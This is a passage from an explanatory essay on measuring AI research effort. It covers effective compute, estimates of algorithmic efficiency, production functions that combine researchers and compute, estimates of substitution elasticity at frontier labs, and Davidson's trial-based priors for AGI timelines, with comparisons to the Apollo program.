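4. Divide the compute needed in the first year by the compute needed in the last. If it was 700 units and is now 1, efficiency has risen 700-fold.

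The third step is the hard one because developers train new models to beat old ones, not to match them with less compute. Researchers therefore often use a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts performance from compute, and attribute any improvement it doesn't explain to better algorithms. Economists estimate productivity in the same way, as the growth left over after counting labor and capital. In both cases, the remainder also includes anything omitted or mismeasured. For AI, that includes better training data and errors in estimates of how much compute a model used, which outsiders have found hard to make since 2024.

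Hernandez and Brown estimated in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model, fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period.

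The 95% interval for the halving time ran from about 5 to 14 months. Compounded over ten years, a 14-month halving time gives a 380-fold gain, and a 5-month halving time gives a 17-million-fold gain. A later critique argued that correcting for bias in the data might cut the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of about ten.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, or a halving every 9 months, which is close to the older estimate. But training time is a proxy for compute only if the hardware stays the same. If faster chips account for part of the drop, algorithms improved by less than 700-fold.

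GPT-2's loss also covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a modern model. Developers now train models further after that, for example to make them better at reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates for the whole process, which range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

### Multiplying the two

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Suppose efficiency grows 3-fold a year, roughly the rate Ho and colleagues found, and a developer starts with a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

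| Year | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 1 | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 9 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 27 | 3.4 × 10²⁸ |

After three years the developer runs 125 times as many operations, and each one achieves what 27 did at the start. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 3,375 times the original compute. If the original 10²⁵ operations cost $25 million, as in the earlier estimate for Chinese developers, the old methods would cost $84 billion and the new methods $3.1 billion at the same chip prices.

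Effective compute grows 15-fold a year in this estimate, and physical compute accounts for about 59% of that growth, measured in logarithms. Ho and colleagues also found that added compute had contributed more than better algorithms. The 15-fold figure is uncertain, though. Epoch AI's interval for growth in physical compute is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, and combining its ends with the ends of the interval for efficiency gives a range of 7-fold to 32-fold a year for effective compute.

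### Counting the product as an input

The main objection to effective compute as a measure of effort is that better algorithms are a result of research. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 10²⁶ operations. One finds a method that needs a third of the compute for the same result, and the other's ideas all fail. The first lab now has three times as much effective compute as the second, though both used the same number of researchers and the same amount of computing power.

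A lab can gain effective compute without doing any research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every developer that adopted it became more efficient. Efficiency also accumulates, whereas effort is an amount per year. A company that dismissed all its researchers would keep the methods they had found, so its next training run would have as much effective compute as before.

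Mixing the two quantities can distort other calculations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They put both at about 3-fold a year, so the ratio is 1. If an analyst measured effort by effective compute, which grows 15-fold a year, the ratio would drop to 0.41. Research would look less than half as productive, only because the efficiency gain would be counted in both the numerator and the denominator.

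That error would affect the paper's answer to when AI progress could speed up without more people or compute. With a ratio of 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15% for that to happen. With a ratio of 0.41, each point would have to raise it by 38%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises it by about 9%, and they think that is generous.

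The distinction between input and product is imperfect. Chips are also the result of research, by Nvidia's engineers among others. But an AI developer pays for each chip it uses, so its compute reflects how much it was willing to spend, while it can copy a published method for free. Training data is harder to classify. Some researchers argue that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data, and companies spend heavily on people who write and check that data. If those researchers are right, part of the measured gain in efficiency reflects effort.

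Defenders of effective compute can reply that nobody designed it to measure only research input. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, effective compute determines how capable an AI system is, while a separate quantity, research effort, determines how fast efficiency improves. Research effort is made up of staff, experiments and AI labor. METR used effective compute to gauge progress in August 2025, when it asked experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, how likely its growth rate was to triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

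The reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up the claim that effective compute measures effort. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the capabilities index, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, the gap is equivalent to having about 2.2 times as much. That is a reasonable way to express how much better one model is, but it doesn't show that Anthropic tried 2.2 times as hard as OpenAI.

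### Gains that grow with scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption fails for the most important invention of the period.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute it took to reach a fixed loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some improvements overlap, but both figures are far below 22,000.

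They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, because the LSTM gained less from each increase in compute. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. At the scale of 2023, an early version of the transformer is 352 times as efficient as the LSTM by this estimate. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data adds 3.7-fold at that scale, and all the smaller improvements add 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these three gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

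That accounts for most of Ho and colleagues' estimate in logarithmic terms, and leaves a 6.5-fold gap that better data and other innovations might explain. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may have been about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold that chips would improve over a decade at the pace of Moore's law.

The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models turns a small error in the slope into a large one. Engineers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well but have done little of this for LSTMs, so the older design may look worse than it is.

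The choice of starting point is a deeper problem, and better experiments would not remove it. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that all use the same modern design, with no new inventions, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at a constant 2-fold when compared with a slightly simpler transformer. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate in the paper, the models' effective compute grows 6.7-fold a year by the first comparison and 4.1-fold by the second.

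Scale also affects what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues write down an extreme case in which

Capability = (the smaller of efficiency and compute) × compute

If algorithmic efficiency is 100 and compute is 10, capability is 100. Raising efficiency to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, whereas under the ordinary formula it would have multiplied capability by ten. Raising compute to 20 increases capability to 400. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the evidence. Labs may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs, and if chips became scarce, they might look for methods that do more with small runs.

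### Which compute?

Developers split their compute among training, experiments and serving customers, so an analyst can choose among several totals. The table multiplies the growth of each total by the same 3-fold gain in efficiency.

| What counts as compute | Growth per year | Effective growth per year | Effective growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 15-fold | 3,375-fold |
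| OpenAI's computing power, 2024–2025 | 4-fold | 12-fold | 1,728-fold |
| All AI chips in the world, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 970-fold |

The growth rate for the world's chips also comes from Epoch AI. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while, because a developer can move chips to training from other uses. A lab that raised the share of research compute going to its final run from 10% to 20% would double its training compute without buying anything or changing its total effort.

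Using the same efficiency gain in every row is also wrong, strictly speaking. Methods that reduce the compute needed for training do not necessarily reduce the compute needed to run the finished model, and Cunningham and colleagues treat the two kinds of efficiency as separate. Epoch AI finds that the dollar cost of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but this also reflects cheaper chips. Experiments have no obvious level of performance to hold fixed, because they produce knowledge.

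Some gains in training increase the compute needed to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was worth as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. Those models also use much more compute each time they answer. Effective training compute would include the gain but not this extra compute.

Inference has also become part of research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding tools for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A total that covered only training runs would omit this compute.

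### When an operation does more work

A physical count also misses chips becoming more useful without doing more arithmetic. A chip writes its reply one piece at a time, and for each piece it has to fetch the model's parameters and a record of the conversation so far from memory. When the chip is waiting for this data, faster memory speeds up the reply but faster arithmetic doesn't. This matters most for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, because their records get long. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expected any shortage of computing to be worst for that kind of work.

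Epoch AI therefore built an index of how well chips run models that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combined this index with chip sales and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The average operation therefore provided about 1.8 times as much capacity to run agents as it had a year earlier.

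That could happen without any improvement in algorithms. Yet an analyst who counted only operations and attributed all remaining gains to algorithms would record a 1.8-fold improvement in software. The finding applies to running agents, and training may have gained less from the new chips.

Software can also save time without reducing the number of operations. Flash Attention does this by organizing a transformer's arithmetic so that the chip spends less time moving data to and from memory. The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 could include savings of this kind, which would not show up in a count of operations.

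### Why Apollo has no effective compute

No physical quantity played the part in Apollo that compute plays in AI. NASA bought computers as one kind of equipment among many, and buying more would not have brought the landing closer in any predictable way. The same was true of propellant. A heavier spacecraft needs more of it, but doubling the propellant would not have improved the guidance system or the spacesuits, and no formula related tons of fuel to progress toward the Moon.

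The efficiency half of the calculation also fails for Apollo. Measuring efficiency gains requires people to reach the same goal repeatedly with fewer resources, as they have with GPT-2's loss. NASA landed on the Moon six times with the same rocket and the same basic spacecraft, which is too little variation to show a trend. A forecaster can say that a new model has a thousand times the effective compute of an old one, but has no similar way to express a project as a multiple of Apollo.

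Even within AI, comparisons need a shared test. The 44-fold gain in matching AlexNet and the 700-fold gain in matching GPT-2 are for different tasks, so they can't be combined into one figure for the whole field.

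## Can people and compute be combined into one measure?

Economists can combine people and compute into one measure, but the result depends on how much weight compute should get and how easily it can replace researchers, and neither is known precisely. They would use a *production function*, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. A bakery's production function would give loaves per day from the number of bakers and ovens. In AI research, the inputs are researchers and compute, and the output is a single figure for research effort.

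### Two formulas

The simplest production function is the Cobb-Douglas function, which dates from 1928:

Research effort = compute^α × researchers^(1 − α)

Compute and researchers are each measured as a multiple of their starting amount, so a lab that has doubled its staff enters 2 for researchers. The exponent α (alpha) is the weight on compute and lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, 1% more compute adds about 0.2% to effort, and 1% more researchers adds about 0.8%. The exponents on compute and researchers add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles effort.

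Suppose a lab doubles its researchers and increases its compute tenfold. With α = 0.2, the compute term is 10^0.2 = 1.58, the researcher term is 2^0.8 = 1.74, and effort rises 2.8-fold. With α = 0.7, the terms are 5.01 and 1.23, and effort rises 6.2-fold.

Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that keeps its costs down will raise its compute per researcher by about σ%. A taxi company with one driver per cab has an elasticity near 0, because it has no use for spare cabs however cheap they become. A power station that can burn either gas or oil has a high one. In Cobb-Douglas, σ is always 1. The constant-elasticity function allows any value:

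Research effort = (α × compute^r + (1 − α) × researchers^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

These examples use equal weights (α = 0.5). If σ is 0.5, r is −1, so the formula averages 1/10 and 1/2 to get 0.3 and inverts that to get 3.3. If σ is 2.58, r is 0.612. The compute term is then 4.10 and the researcher term is 1.53. Their average is 2.81, and raising that to the power 1/0.612 gives 5.4. As σ approaches 0, effort approaches the smaller of the two multiples, which is 2. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but it approaches Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches 1 from either side.

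| Weight on compute | σ | Researchers double, compute rises tenfold | Only researchers double | Only compute rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | near 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.58 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

This lab's effort doubles if measured by headcount and rises tenfold if measured by operations. When σ is near 0, the headcount is right, because the lab has more compute than its people can use. At the same σ, the count of operations would be right if compute had doubled and staff had risen tenfold. The headcount is also closer when compute's weight is 0.2 or σ is 0.5, but the count of operations is closer when the weight is 0.7 or σ is 2.58.

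The value of σ matters most below 1. In this example, moving it from 0 to 1 raises effort from 2 to 4.5, while moving it from 1 to infinity raises effort only to 6. When σ is below 1, the number of staff also limits how far compute can raise effort. At σ = 0.5 and with doubled staff, effort could never rise more than 4-fold, however much compute the lab bought.

The ceiling can be very high, though. In one case in Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, r = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), and output could rise up to 32-fold if research labor grew without limit while compute stayed fixed. At σ = 0.5, it could only double. The exponent of 2.56 in Tadepalli's model of AI research labor corresponds to σ of about 0.6 between research tasks.

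### What weight should compute get?

One estimate of the weight comes from payrolls. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses a Cobb-Douglas function to explain five decades of AI research. It measures compute as the computing power of American computers, estimated from official investment figures and falling hardware prices, and labor as the number of Americans employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists.

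Compute's weight comes from official statistics on the American scientific research and development services industry. In 2017, employee pay was about 80% of that industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other firms. Everything else made up the other 20%, so compute's weight is 0.20. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives 0.45.

The only number left to fit was then the starting level for each measure of output. The formula explained 88% of the variation in the number of AI papers published each year, 93% for patents, and between 66% and 79% for tests of AI performance such as chess ratings and image recognition. The weight also offers an explanation for why papers and patents grew much more slowly than computing power. Each doubling of compute raises output by 15%, so output doubles after five doublings of compute. Computing power doubled about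 every two years, and papers and patents doubled about every ten.

Test performance improved much faster, with doubling times of 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that the gap arose because they assumed a constant share of all computing went to AI, when the true share was rising. Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

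A weight of 0.20 is a poor fit for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. They rent most of their compute, and value added excludes rent because it is a purchase from another firm. An AI company could spend ten times as much on cloud computing as on staff, and the ratio of its payroll to its value added would not reflect it. The industry also includes many laboratories that do little computing.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the weight from AI research itself. They collected 136 results on two computer-vision tasks, recognizing what is in an image and locating objects in it. For each result they estimated the compute used and the skill of the research team, which they inferred from its members' publication records. They then measured how much each input contributed to improvement over the previous best result. Their estimates imply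 that a lab spending its money well would put 29% to 44% of it into compute, compared with the 3% to 20% that goes to equipment in most American science and engineering.

With those weights, the lab in the example would increase its effort 3.2- to 4.1-fold. But the results date from 2012 to 2021, before the largest language models, and Besiroglu and colleagues could count only the compute used in final training runs. They expected the noise from this limitation to make compute look less important than it was.

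Company budgets suggest an even higher weight for compute. In a Cobb-Douglas function, a lab that divides its budget well spends a share of it on compute equal to compute's weight. Based on Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending, compute made up at least 59% to 75% of combined spending on research compute and staff, depending on the company. With those shares as weights, effort in the example rises 5.2-fold to 6.7-fold.

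If compute's true weight were 0.2 at a company that spends 70% of its research budget on compute, the average dollar spent on staff would contribute more than nine times as much as the average dollar spent on compute. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the same ratio holds for the next dollar. Companies competing this hard would probably notice such a large mistake. The inference isn't certain, because good researchers are scarce and a company can't hire twice as many at the going rate. In that case, compute's true weight is lower than its share of spending. But compute was also scarce in 2026, which has the opposite effect.

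Chip makers' profits should stay in these shares, because a lab choosing between a chip and a researcher compares the prices it would pay.

### Can compute stand in for researchers?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ at frontier AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that could do all of a researcher's thinking would set off runaway progress without any more chips. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips for experiments limits research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Runaway progress would then be possible only if each improvement made the next one proportionally easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could cause runaway progress. If σ is above 1, runaway progress is at least possible.

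They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They then estimated σ from the way companies responded to prices:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ near 0 keeps about the same compute per employee, one with σ = 1 doubles it, and one with σ = 2.58 increases it 6-fold. The estimate from the companies' actual behavior was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had increased their compute per employee by more than Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) predicts. By this estimate, compute replaces researchers easily.

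Whitfill and Wu also measured research compute as the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, because a lab developing large models has to test ideas at close to full scale. They divided research compute by the compute used to train the company's models that year, then multiplied by a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. With this measure, the estimate of σ became −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

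The two results differ because the price of an operation has fallen while the price of an experiment has risen. If an operation gets 23% cheaper each year and training runs grow 5-fold, a full-size experiment costs nearly 4 times as much a year later, a far faster rise than that of pay. Measured in operations, compute was getting cheaper and the companies bought more of it, which suggests that they were substituting compute for people. Measured in experiments, compute was getting more expensive and they kept buying it, which suggests that they could not do without it.

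Whether measured effort rises or falls can even depend on the choice of unit. Suppose a lab doubles its researchers and quadruples its research compute in a year when training runs grow 5-fold. It can then run only 80% as many full-size experiments as before. With equal weights and σ = 1, effort rises 2.8-fold if the second input is compute and 1.3-fold if it is experiments. If the second input is experiments and σ is near 0, effort falls by 20%, even though the lab has more researchers and more compute.

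The data for the experiment version are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This made the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that this version "could be badly wrong" as a result. A company that always runs the same number of experiments, whatever they cost, will look as if it can't substitute between researchers and compute, and here the assumption produced that pattern. The equation explains 98% of the variation, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because it uses training compute to predict research compute, which was assumed to be one-third of training compute.

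Later figures conflict with the one-third ratio. Denain and Wu's breakdown, published through Epoch AI, implies that companies spent about three to nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the estimate of σ, but an error that changed over time would, and the ratio probably did change as models grew.

The version with plain compute rests on better data, but it has problems too:

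- The staff counts include everyone, not just researchers. This does no harm if the mix stayed the same.
- Only DeepMind's and OpenAI's pay figures came from financial statements, and OpenAI's covered only 2016 to 2018. The rest came from job postings, salary websites and news reports.
- If researchers got better at using computers, both their pay and their compute would have risen, and the method would mistake this for substitution. Whitfill and Wu checked by using local wages for skilled workers in place of the companies' own, and σ came out at 2.77.

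The result also depends on the period and on the price of compute. With data from 2020 onward, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. With a different adjustment to compute prices, it is 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test, but that is generous for this one, because σ is below 1. Whether σ is above or below 1 matters a great deal for judging whether AI progress could run away. It matters less for measuring effort. With equal weights, the lab in the example increases its effort 4.3-fold at σ = 0.89, 5.0-fold at 1.49 and 5.4-fold at 2.58.

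Choosing between the two versions is harder. Whitfill and Wu point out that if plain compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed enormously. The finding that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale also suggests that small tests can mislead. But compute per employee has changed by several powers of ten without a shortage of either input halting progress, so σ for plain compute is unlikely to be close to 0. Most likely, researchers can replace a good deal of compute in small experiments and much less in large ones, but nobody has data that could confirm this.

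### Using the companies' own spending

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula. Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's authors, and it describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. Its approach uses the same fact about spending shares, which holds for any production function with constant returns if the company minimizes its costs. At any given moment, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1%. Growth in effort is therefore a weighted average:

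Growth in effort = the sum, over all inputs, of share of research spending × growth in that input

The inputs are human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems as researchers. Even if companies don't minimize costs perfectly, the share they spend on each input shows what they believe it is worth.

OpenAI's plans for 2026 show how much the shares assigned to staff and compute matter. The company meant to increase its staff 1.8-fold and its compute spending 3.1-fold. If the price of compute fell 23%, that spending would buy about 4 times as much computing. If all staff are counted as researchers, effort would grow 3.1-fold with a compute share of 70%, and 2.1-fold with a share of 20%. When both inputs grow at the same rate, the shares make no difference. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues put growth in both staff and experiment compute at about 3-fold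 a year, so they could use 3-fold for effort without knowing the shares.

Dollar spending gives the same result if it is deflated correctly. Suppose a lab triples its research spending, with 70% going to compute that gets 23% cheaper and 30% to staff whose pay rises 10%. The average price of its inputs falls by 14%, so its effort rises 3.5-fold. Deflating by a consumer price index would give an increase of a little under 3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI research, and they ask companies to build their own and publish it with their total research spending.

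They also ask companies for:

- the share of research spending that goes to people, to experiments and to running AI systems for research, with its growth over time;
- staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and show seniority;
- the training compute of models released since 2024.

They found no data on spending to run AI systems for research. OpenAI said that its coding tools' share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but not what the share was. If the share of research spending that went to running AI systems had risen from 0.05% to 5%, the increase would have added only about 5% to effort, because AI's weight in the measure would have been tiny for most of that time. A rise from 0.5% to 50% would have added about 64%.

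*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a simpler form of this disclosure, in which companies report compute's percentage of their total research spending. It rates this as highly feasible because companies already track such costs for budgets and taxes. The proposal is meant to detect automation, since compute's share should rise as AI systems take over researchers' work. Analysts could also use the share to weight compute in a combined measure. The two uses can conflict, however, because an analyst can't tell from a rising share alone whether AI systems replaced people or the company ran bigger experiments.

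Shares alone don't reveal σ either. Cunningham and colleagues say the best way to find it would be to give teams random amounts of staff and compute and see how much each team achieved. That would be expensive, so they suggest that companies could vary the amount of AI labor instead, or just survey research managers. The managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

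The answers would give a rough value for σ. With equal weights and σ = 1, doubling either input alone raises effort 1.41-fold, and 1.41 × 1.41 = 2, the same as doubling both. At σ = 0.5, doubling either alone raises effort 1.33-fold, and the product is only 1.78. At σ = 2.58, the figures are 1.47 and 2.15. If the product is less than the gain from doubling both, people and compute are complements. This works even if extra effort brings diminishing progress, since that shrinks all three answers in the same way. The managers would be guessing, but they make this choice as part of their job.

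### Would more capable AI raise effort enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues also used their model to ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no more people or compute. That requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

Return to research × gain in effort per capability point × capability points per unit of growth in efficiency > 1

In their calibration, the return to research is 1, and each unit of growth in efficiency (a 2.7-fold increase) adds about 6.5 capability points. Each capability point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching between them would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

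The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them about 4 times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI. Spreading the 4-fold gain over those 16 points gives the figure of about 9% per point.

With 9%, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. At that level, AI still speeds up research, but each gain is smaller than the last. A 10% gain in efficiency would lead to another gain of about 5.6%, then 3.2%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier pace is compatible with this, because a loop below the threshold can still make progress faster.

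Even the 9% is uncertain. The engineers reported on their own work, and people are only one input to research, so the figure depends on the production function. If staff have a weight of 0.3 in a Cobb-Douglas function, making them 4 times as productive raises effort only 1.5-fold, or 2.6% per point. With Douglas and Verstyuk's weight of 0.8 for labor, the increase would be about 7% per point. If σ were near 0 and experiments were the limit, effort would not rise at all. The threshold is equally uncertain because it depends on how fast efficiency and effort have grown.

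The more serious weakness is that 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the number to rise. Their calculation is decent evidence that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over that period, but much weaker evidence about late 2026.

### Companies with little compute

Labs with strong researchers and few chips offer a way to test the formulas, which make different predictions when two labs have equally good staff but one has a tenth of the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

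| Weight on compute | σ | Effort relative to the richer lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2.58 | 46% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.5 | near 0 | 10% |

The best-known case is DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests within months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that training o1 took ten times as many. This seems to support the formulas in which good staff can make up for having fewer chips.

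Much of that success may have come from copying, though. A lab can learn from a rival's publications, from people it hires, or from the news that something works. A small team of academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. A lab can also train its model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI thinks distillation might cut the compute needed to reach a given level several-fold. All of these methods improve a lab's model without increasing its research effort, so two labs with similar models may have put in very different amounts of effort.

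The better test is who discovers new methods first, and companies with more compute have the advantage there. Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek has contributed well-regarded methods for saving compute, which it had good reason to look for because it was short of chips. But the companies' staff also differ, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is about twofold after allowing for living costs.

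Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that other advantages probably can't make up for having a tenth as much. Epoch AI says this judgment rests on limited evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with a compute weight as low as 0.2. At that weight, a lab with a tenth of a rival's compute could catch up by employing 1.8 times as many equally good researchers, which would cost much less than buying the chips.

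Smaller differences in compute don't determine which lab leads. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI by Epoch AI's estimates, yet a year later its Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the capabilities index. If algorithms were equally good, OpenAI's extra compute would have been worth only about 2.5 points on the index, and better methods can outweigh that. Anthropic was also closing the compute gap, because its compute spending was growing faster than OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably less capable than expected for their size.

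### What kind of function would fit Apollo?

Apollo's people and equipment resembled taxi drivers and cabs, with σ well below 1 for any given design. A crew could test only one rocket stage at a time, and no number of extra engineers could fire an engine without a test stand. A Cobb-Douglas function weighted by Apollo's cost shares would give people a weight of about 0.6 and everything else 0.4. Doubling NASA's staff and buying ten times as many test stands, rockets and launch pads would then have raised its effort 3.8-fold, which isn't believable because most of the test stands would have stood empty.

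The same was true of the parts of the program. A landing needed the Saturn V, the command module and the lunar module all to work. If each had a 90% chance of working, the mission had a 73% chance, and a perfect rocket would have raised that to only 81%. When the Saturn's second stage ran into trouble, progress on the other stages couldn't make up for it. NASA could shift engineers and money to a part that was behind schedule, but it couldn't replace that part with more of another.

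Nobody can estimate Apollo's σ the way Whitfill and Wu estimated it for AI. Their method only works if the price of one input changes a lot relative to the other, as the price of compute did. In the 1960s, engineers' pay and aerospace equipment prices probably changed at rates within a few percent a year of each other. NASA was also a single buyer with one goal, and it chose its mix of inputs to meet a deadline as well as to save money.

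A low σ explains why a headcount works better for Apollo than for AI. If people and equipment have to grow together, either one tracks the whole effort, and so does the budget after adjusting for price changes. Apollo's people and equipment didn't grow exactly in step, because NASA built most of its facilities before the workforce peaked. But no input grew tenfold while another only doubled, so the choice of formula for combining them would have made little difference.

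## How does the choice of measure change a forecast of AGI?

Changing the measure of effort can raise the forecast probability of AGI two- to fourfold, even when the forecaster's other beliefs stay the same. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 4% when counting calendar years of research, 8% when counting researcher-years and 15% when counting compute. Much of the difference arises because researchers and compute were growing quickly, so using either as the measure means counting more attempts at AGI in the years ahead.

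Davidson based the forecast on how much time, labor and compute had gone into AI research since the Dartmouth workshop launched the field in 1956, and on the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. He deliberately left out what AI systems could do, which made the forecast a starting point for others to adjust with more evidence. It is a good test of different measures because it depends mostly on the inputs.

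### Research as a series of trials

Davidson treated AI research as a series of *trials*, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Every failure is a reason to think the task is harder. The updating rule is

Chance on the next trial = v ÷ (n + v/p)

Here p is the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success that the forecaster would have given the first trial, and n is the number of trials that have failed. The number v, called *virtual successes*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to p, as though the forecaster had already seen v successes in v/p trials.

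Suppose an angler at an unfamiliar lake expects a 10% chance of a catch each hour, then catches nothing for ten hours. With v = 1, the chance for the next hour falls to 1 ÷ (10 + 10), or 5%. With v = 10, which represents more confidence in the initial 10%, it falls only to 10 ÷ (10 + 100), or about 9%. Davidson preferred a v between 0.5 and 1 for AGI, since nobody had good grounds for confidence about how hard AGI would be to develop.

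Laplace's version of this rule, with v = 1 and p = 1/2, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have put a 91% chance on AGI within ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious project. Davidson's central estimate for p was 1/300 per calendar year.

When v = 1, the chance of success within the next m trials has a simple form:

Chance within m trials = m ÷ (m + n + 1/p − 1)

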